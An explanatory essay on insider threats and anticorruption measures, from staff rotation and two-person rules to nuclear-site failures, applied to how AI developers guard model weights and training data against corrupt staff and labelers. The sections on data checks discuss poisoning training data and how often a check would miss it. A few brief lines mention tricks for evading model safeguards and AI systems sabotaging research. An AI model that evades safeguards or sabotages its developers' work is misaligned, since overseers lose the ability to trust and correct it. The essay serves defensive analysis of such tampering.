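Many governments rotate staff between posts so that officials and bribers don't have time to build a relationship. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes customs services that move officers between offices at regular intervals. The reasoning is that a briber who pays first has to trust the official to return the favor, since neither side can take a broken deal to court, and that this trust grows with repeated dealings.

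Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* tested the idea in a laboratory game between potential bribers and officials. Some participants kept the same partner, while others got a new one each round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of bribes and the number of harmful decisions they led to.

Later experiments mostly agree, though they differ on whether rotation discourages the briber or the official. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favor to a stranger, and that German participants playing firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

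These participants were playing for modest sums and did not risk prison. In a real workplace, rotation also loses expertise, and a determined briber can follow an official to a new post or get an introduction to the successor. Rotation is also likely to do little against a corrupter who needs only one favor, such as a password reset from a help-desk worker, because the favor is done before the worker is rotated.

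### Two people can agree to cheat

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. The rule is weaker if corrupt employees can recruit honest partners. Suppose 1 percent of staff are corrupt and the company pairs people at random. Both members will be corrupt in only one pair in 10,000. If a corrupt employee also has a 10 percent chance of persuading an honest partner to join in, about one pair in 480 is compromised. That is about 20 times as many, but still better than relying on one person, who would be corrupt one time in 100.

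Laboratory results are less encouraging. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that participants behaved more corruptly when two of them had to make the official's decision together than when one made it alone. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

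A partner may make corruption easier by sharing the blame or supplying an excuse. Schickora's result is a good reason not to assume that a second signature always helps, but it probably applies better to committee decisions than to two-person access to a vault. Two officials who discuss a decision and both gain from a bribe have a common interest, while a partner who is assigned at the last minute, gets no share of the money and can report the other has much less reason to take part.

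Coercion can also defeat the rule. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe how the thieves held both managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey considered such a conspiracy highly credible.

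### Staged temptations

Some police forces test their officers' honesty by giving them a chance to misbehave. An undercover colleague might hand in a "lost" wallet full of cash to see whether it reaches the property office. New York's police department has used both random tests and tests aimed at officers already under suspicion.

There is much less evidence for these tests than for audits. It is hard to tell from the number of officers who fail whether testing reduces corruption, because there is usually no comparison group. A high pass rate could mean that the officers are honest, or that they recognize the tests. Targeted tests can provide evidence against particular suspects, but their failure rate won't apply to the whole force.

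The argument for deterrence is stronger in theory, particularly where real bribe offers are rare. Suppose corrupters approach two of a data vendor's workers in a year, and the vendor stages two fake approaches and tells everyone it does this. A worker who receives an offer then has a 50 percent chance of talking to a tester. If a worker who takes a real bribe has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fake offers raise the overall chance to 55 percent. The smallest bribe that the worker in the earlier example would accept would rise from $756 to about $8,300. Fake offers would be less effective against a corrupter who recruits through friends, as Sargsyan did.

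The main objection to testing employees with fake bribes is entrapment, or inducing someone to commit an offense they would not otherwise have committed. In the United States, a defendant who can show this may escape conviction. The defense doesn't normally stop a private employer from dismissing someone, but the test can still be unfair. If a company offers a labeler a million dollars to change one rating, it learns very little about how the labeler would respond to a bribe they might really receive. A fairer test would offer a realistic sum and not press anyone who refused. It could also measure whether people report the offer, which may be more useful than knowing who refuses it.

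The people who run tests can be dishonest too. At Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a security contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses for its guards' performance in mock attacks. Bunn and Sagan report that managers had told the guards, up to three weeks in advance, which buildings the attackers would target. Some guards had also disabled the sensors that registered laser hits on them.

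### What nuclear sites do

Nuclear weapons programs combine several of these measures. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program screens people before they work with nuclear weapons and then monitors them for signs of trouble such as drug use, debt or mental illness. Under the two-person rule, nobody should be alone with a weapon. Civilian nuclear plants also run background checks and expect workers to report worrying behavior.

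Bunn and Sagan collected cases in which precautions against insiders failed. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years at a Russian plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it. A background check at hiring would not have helped if he turned to crime only later. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests.

Sharif Mobley is closer to the low-level profile. He did maintenance and carried supplies at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and could move around without an escort except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Nobody has linked him to any sabotage at the plants, so his case doesn't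 show that a report would have prevented an attack.

Insiders also learn where the defenses are weak. At one Russian institute, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the building next door kept triggering it. An insider planning a theft would have known to do it on a Thursday. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under investigation.

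These cases show that the precautions can fail, but not how often they do. Bunn and Sagan deliberately looked for failures, and a program's successes may leave no trace, because someone deterred from stealing uranium won't appear in any statistics.

The success rate of reliability programs is very hard to measure because thefts are rare. Suppose a group of sites would suffer one theft every 20 years on average without a program. With a useless program, they would still have a 37 percent chance of going 20 years without a theft. The chance of going without one falls to 5 percent only after about 60 years. A theft might also go unnoticed. In the known thefts of nuclear material whose circumstances investigators never established, nobody had realized that the material was missing.

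Olken and the Gujarat researchers could measure success in a year or two because the misconduct they studied was common. Testing a program against rare crimes requires measuring something more frequent, such as how many staff report a staged attempt to corrupt them or how many planted errors a reviewer finds. Such tests don't show whether the people who pass them would also stop a real thief.

### Most people who fail a screening test are innocent

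Another problem with background checks and software that monitors employees' behavior is that, when corruption is rare, most of the people they flag may be honest. Suppose 1 in 10,000 staff is corrupt, and a test flags 90 percent of corrupt people and 1 percent of honest ones. Among a million staff, the test would flag 90 of the 100 corrupt people and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about 1 in 112 of the people flagged would be corrupt.

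The table shows how the result changes with the share of corrupt staff and the false-alarm rate. The test catches 90 percent of corrupt people in every row.

| Share of staff who are corrupt | Honest staff flagged | Flagged people who are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 percent | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 percent | About 1 in 2 |

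At a vendor with 30,000 contractors, the test in the first row would flag about 300 honest people and probably two or three corrupt ones. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unjust and would give honest contractors another reason to think good behavior doesn't protect their jobs.

Warning signs can seem much more useful in hindsight. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of IT sabotage in which 97 percent of the insiders had caused concern among colleagues or supervisors before they acted, and 92 percent of the cases followed a setback at work such as a demotion or dismissal. But the study started with known saboteurs. If 5 percent of honest employees also cause concern at some point, and 1 employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, only about 1 in 500 of the employees who cause concern will be a saboteur. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats*, which draws on 35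 years of research, acknowledges significant gaps in the understanding of such threats.

A flag can still help an employer decide whom to examine more closely. If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 45 percent of the people who fail both will be corrupt. Two background checks that rely on the same records would not be independent, but a background check and a recheck of the person's work might be nearly independent. Rechecking work can also be discreet, since a reviewer can repeat some of a labeler's ratings without accusing anyone.

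Too many false alarms can also teach staff to ignore the real ones. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had largely stopped checking. When guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall, they assumed it was construction work.

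## What do AI developers do about insiders now, and which proven measures are missing?

Leading AI developers now hire former intelligence officers, restrict entry to parts of their offices and, in at least one case, require two people to approve access to model weights. Most of the measures they have made public protect secrets from employees and visitors. They have published much less about protecting training data from the contractors who write and rate it.

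### Turnstiles, tents and background checks

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to describe its risks in a filing with US securities regulators. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company and that it expected more to try. Anthropic also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

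According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times investigation, Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. The company says it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It is unclear how much of this applies to contractors.

Anthropic's own documents are more specific about the weights. Plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes on its policy page, would end permanent high-level access to them. Employees would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. The plans also included fake model weights as bait for intruders and regular sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic called these plans non-binding, but in May 2025 it reported that its security measures included two-person authorization and limits on how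 fast data could leave its systems. It aimed these measures at attackers who don't work for a state.

OpenAI put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security in August 2025, and has also hired from the CIA. It has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones. The separation may be a response to the discovery of a recorder in an executive conference room in September 2026, or it may be an earlier precaution that failed to keep the recorder out. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after the arrest in that case.

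Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This reduces the number of people who could overhear a secret, but it can't stop someone who works in the building or affect a labeler who works from home.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for most of the dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, Google could follow most of these recommendations without any special protection against its own staff.

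### Insiders that the safety frameworks leave out

A safety framework is a document setting out the dangers a developer expects from its models and the precautions it intends to take. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

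The policy later set a security standard called ASL-3 for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. At first the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer working for a capable foreign intelligence service. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, including those with no link to a government. It defined them as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover a junior engineer who could request such access. It still covered mainly the insiders who were least able to steal the weights, such as data labelers. Commentators disagreed about whether the exclusion also applied to people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's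 models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains this change. The company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought a widely shared trick for evading the safeguards was a more likely cause than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but a single employee who posted them online would give the unguarded model to anyone with enough computing power. For AI research, the company worried more about AI systems sabotaging its work than about stolen weights, but this reasoning doesn't cover a human employee who sabotages a model.

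Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a broader goal for insiders than the 2025 policy but a weaker commitment. It recommends that, once models can automate AI research, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would apply to employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", which would address Banerjee and Aarne's worry about executives. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its safeguards.

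The policy also deals only with catastrophes. If someone paid a contractor to make Claude recommend a certain medicine, the contractor would be a corrupt insider, but the harm would be too small for the policy to cover.

Other developers' frameworks have less detail on insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards that work against malicious people inside and outside the company. The passage it quotes from Google DeepMind's framework is about models that undermine human control, not people.

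### Regulators and outside auditors

California and New York require frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer must follow its published plan, but neither state sets a minimum standard for what the plan contains. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to protect against insider threats.

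*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposed in April 2026 that developers also send regulators an annex about insiders, kept confidential because a public version might help a corrupt employee plan around the defenses. The annex would give approximate numbers of employees and contractors who can use an internal model, retrain it or access its weights, with a separate count of those who can use versions with reduced safeguards. It would also cover background checks for high-risk jobs, security violations, and tests of whether an insider could get past the defenses with a foreign intelligence service's help.

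Regulators could use these numbers to compare companies. If one developer lets 30 people reach its weights and another lets 300, the second has many more people to protect from anyone who might try to corrupt them. But a labeler who works on a vendor's web page might not appear in any of the three counts. To judge the risk of tampering, a regulator would also need to know how many people can add, change or discard training data, and who employs them.

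The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard to apply.

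None of the six companies is mainly a data vendor, and it is unclear whether the standards will cover contractors. If they cover only employees, a developer could comply while thousands of people at vendors still handle its training data without any new checks.

If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the factory auditors in Gujarat. The government could reduce this conflict as researchers did there, by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. But there are so few companies, and probably so few qualified auditors, that each auditor would soon be auditing the same companies again.

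### Matching checks to jobs

The table matches measures to jobs and gives each measure's status in December 2026. "Unknown" means the public information discussed above doesn't show whether developers use a measure. Some may use it without disclosing it.

| People to check | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data labelers | Identity checks | In use at Outlier |
| Data labelers | Hidden repeat questions | Unknown |
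| Data labelers | Random assignment of tasks | Unknown in general, and not used in one OpenAI project |
| Quality reviewers | Back-checks, especially of rejected work | Unknown |
| Anyone who handles training data | Records of who supplied and changed each item | Partly announced by Anthropic |
| Engineers and administrators | Two-person approval for access to weights | In use at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere |
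| Help-desk workers | A second approval for resetting sensitive accounts | Unknown |
| Outside evaluators | Pay that doesn't depend on the developer | Anthropic has announced a policy proposal |
| Employees and contractors | A confidential way to report bribe offers | Proposed for employees, unknown for contractors |
| Employees | Staged bribe offers or other integrity tests | Proposed by RAND |

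The Gujarat experiment provides the best evidence for random assignment, back-checks and independent pay. None of the three is known to be in general use for AI training data or evaluation. Developers report using background checks and monitoring, but there is much less evidence that these work.

Hidden repeats are questions that a vendor has asked before or already knows the answer to, mixed in with a labeler's ordinary work. They are cheap. If a comparison takes two minutes and the labeler earns $15 an hour, adding 5,000 repeats to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons costs $2,500 in wages. Getting three ratings for every comparison instead of one would add $100,000.

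However, random repeats can easily miss a narrow attack. Suppose a corrupt labeler distorts only answers about one subject, which makes up 2 percent of the work. A random sample of 25 repeats has only a 40 percent chance of including any questions on that subject. The vendor could improve the odds by repeating more questions about subjects that someone might pay to influence, such as medicines or elections.

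Assigning tasks at random would make it harder for labelers to pick the ones a briber cares about. On OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors choose tasks from a list. A vendor that switched to a random draw would have to protect the draw from its own IT staff, because IT workers at the port of Toamasina apparently helped brokers get around a random draw there.

A back-check on a reviewer should include rejected work as well as approved work. If honest rejections split evenly between two kinds of answer, ten in a row would all be of the same kind only about once in 512 times. But the checker has to know which two kinds to compare to notice such a pattern. Someone reviewing the rejections one by one might conclude only that ten labelers had been careless.

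### Tracing and checking training data

A good record of training data would show which account supplied each item, which instructions applied at the time, and who reviewed the item or changed it afterwards. If a vendor then caught a corrupt labeler, the developer could find and remove all of that person's comparisons instead of discarding the whole batch. Records wouldn't identify the person behind a rented account, though they might show that 40 accounts always worked in the same pattern.

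Anthropic has announced a similar plan for its own operations. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development activities. Anthropic plans to have AI search these records for problems, including concerning behavior by people and AI systems. It is unclear from the roadmap whether the records will include work done at data vendors. The 2024 plans also called for records of where software came from, but these covered programs, not labelers' ratings.

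Anthropic has also stopped routinely running one check, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The check examined the rewards used in training and a sample of post-training data for serious conflicts with the published principles for its model Claude. The company stopped because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later run on another sample flagged nothing.

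The result is reassuring about obvious problems but is weak evidence that there are no hidden ones. The check looked for conflicts that Claude could detect, and a flipped preference between two decent answers might not count as one. Suppose a check examined 1,000 items and had a 50 percent chance of recognizing each poisoned one. If 0.1 percent of the data were poisoned, which was enough to corrupt a safety classifier in Bowers and colleagues' experiment, the check would find nothing 61 percent of the time. Developers could learn how much to trust a clean result by planting some poisoned examples and counting how many the check caught.

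Stopping the check may also have weakened deterrence, which seems to have been the main benefit of the road audits in Olken's study. Occasional, unpredictable checks might keep some of that deterrence at a lower cost.

Anthropic's engineers have also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who secretly replaced the model with an altered copy, but not a labeler who had poisoned it during training, because the official weights would already be poisoned.

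### Evaluators' pay and bribe reports

Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. It also wants to avoid reviewers whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewers. These rules are stricter than those for Gujarat's auditors under the old system, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers. Outside review is also required only in some cases, mainly when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

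Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. Paying evaluators from a common fund would make it easier for them to report bad news, but someone would still have to repeat part of their work to catch an individual who had taken a bribe.

Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, with a choice of at least two recipients, and promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. Someone who has been offered a bribe needs a slightly different channel, because nobody may have broken the policy yet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks whether companies have confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. A labeler may have nobody to report to, since the suspicious message could come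 from a team lead and the labeler may not know which developer the work is for.

A reward could make reporting more attractive. The worker in the earlier bribe calculation would accept any bribe above $756. If the worker could instead earn $1,000 by reporting the offer, the bribe would have to be worth more than the reward, which would raise the smallest acceptable bribe to about $1,867. The pay rise in that example had a somewhat larger effect, but the employer had to give it to every worker, while the vendor would pay the reward only when someone made a report. Two workers might fake an offer and split the money, so the vendor would need evidence such as messages or a payment.

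### Privacy, nationality and speed

Some of these checks intrude on workers much more than others. Outlier's tracking of its workers has led to privacy complaints, and it includes general labelers, who have little influence over a model. Hidden repeats test the quality of the work without a camera in the worker's home. A vendor could start with those and investigate a worker more closely only when something in their work justified it.

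Anthropic's planned monitoring of AI development will affect better-paid staff too, and its usefulness will depend on the number of false alarms. If the company's systems record a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, investigators will have ten false alarms to check daily. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, they will have 1,000 to check and may start to ignore alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did.

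A company worried about foreign spies may start to distrust everyone from a particular country. If 500 employees have family there and one secretly works for its government, a company that suspects all 500 is wrong about 499 of them. Suspecting people because of their national origin would also have missed Christina Chapman, the American who helped North Koreans get remote jobs, and Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, the American officials who spied for Moscow. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for national security.

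A government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in its country, so suspicion of employees with ties to that country reflects a real danger. But an employee who expects to lose the job because of such a threat has good reason to hide it. Vetting people according to what they can access, as the draft Security Level 5 standard recommends, is fairer and focuses effort on the jobs where corruption would do the most harm.

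Security can also slow research. Anthropic has built prototype environments to test how much extreme precautions would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that it could move to isolated networks within one or two years, though by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. If such precautions slowed 1,000 researchers by 5 percent, the company would lose the work of 50 people. Two-person approval takes much less staff time. If researchers make 50 requests a week for direct access to the weights and each takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, approvals take about eight hours a week.

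### When dissent looks like a leak

Restricting information also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minor omissions. The company said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. The change probably reduces the risk of a leak, but some employees who might have disagreed with a report will no longer see all the evidence.

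A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a security violation from dissent. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

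The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a legitimate concern. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may conclude that it is safer not to raise concerns.

That would be bad for security as well as for debate, because employees often see weaknesses before managers do. AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. An employee who is afraid to criticize the company may also be afraid to report a strange offer from an outsider, particularly if the report goes to the team that investigates leaks. A developer could reduce that fear by having different people receive reports and investigate leaks. It could also agree in advance on what staff may tell an outside evaluator,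 so that researchers know beforehand whether a conversation is allowed.
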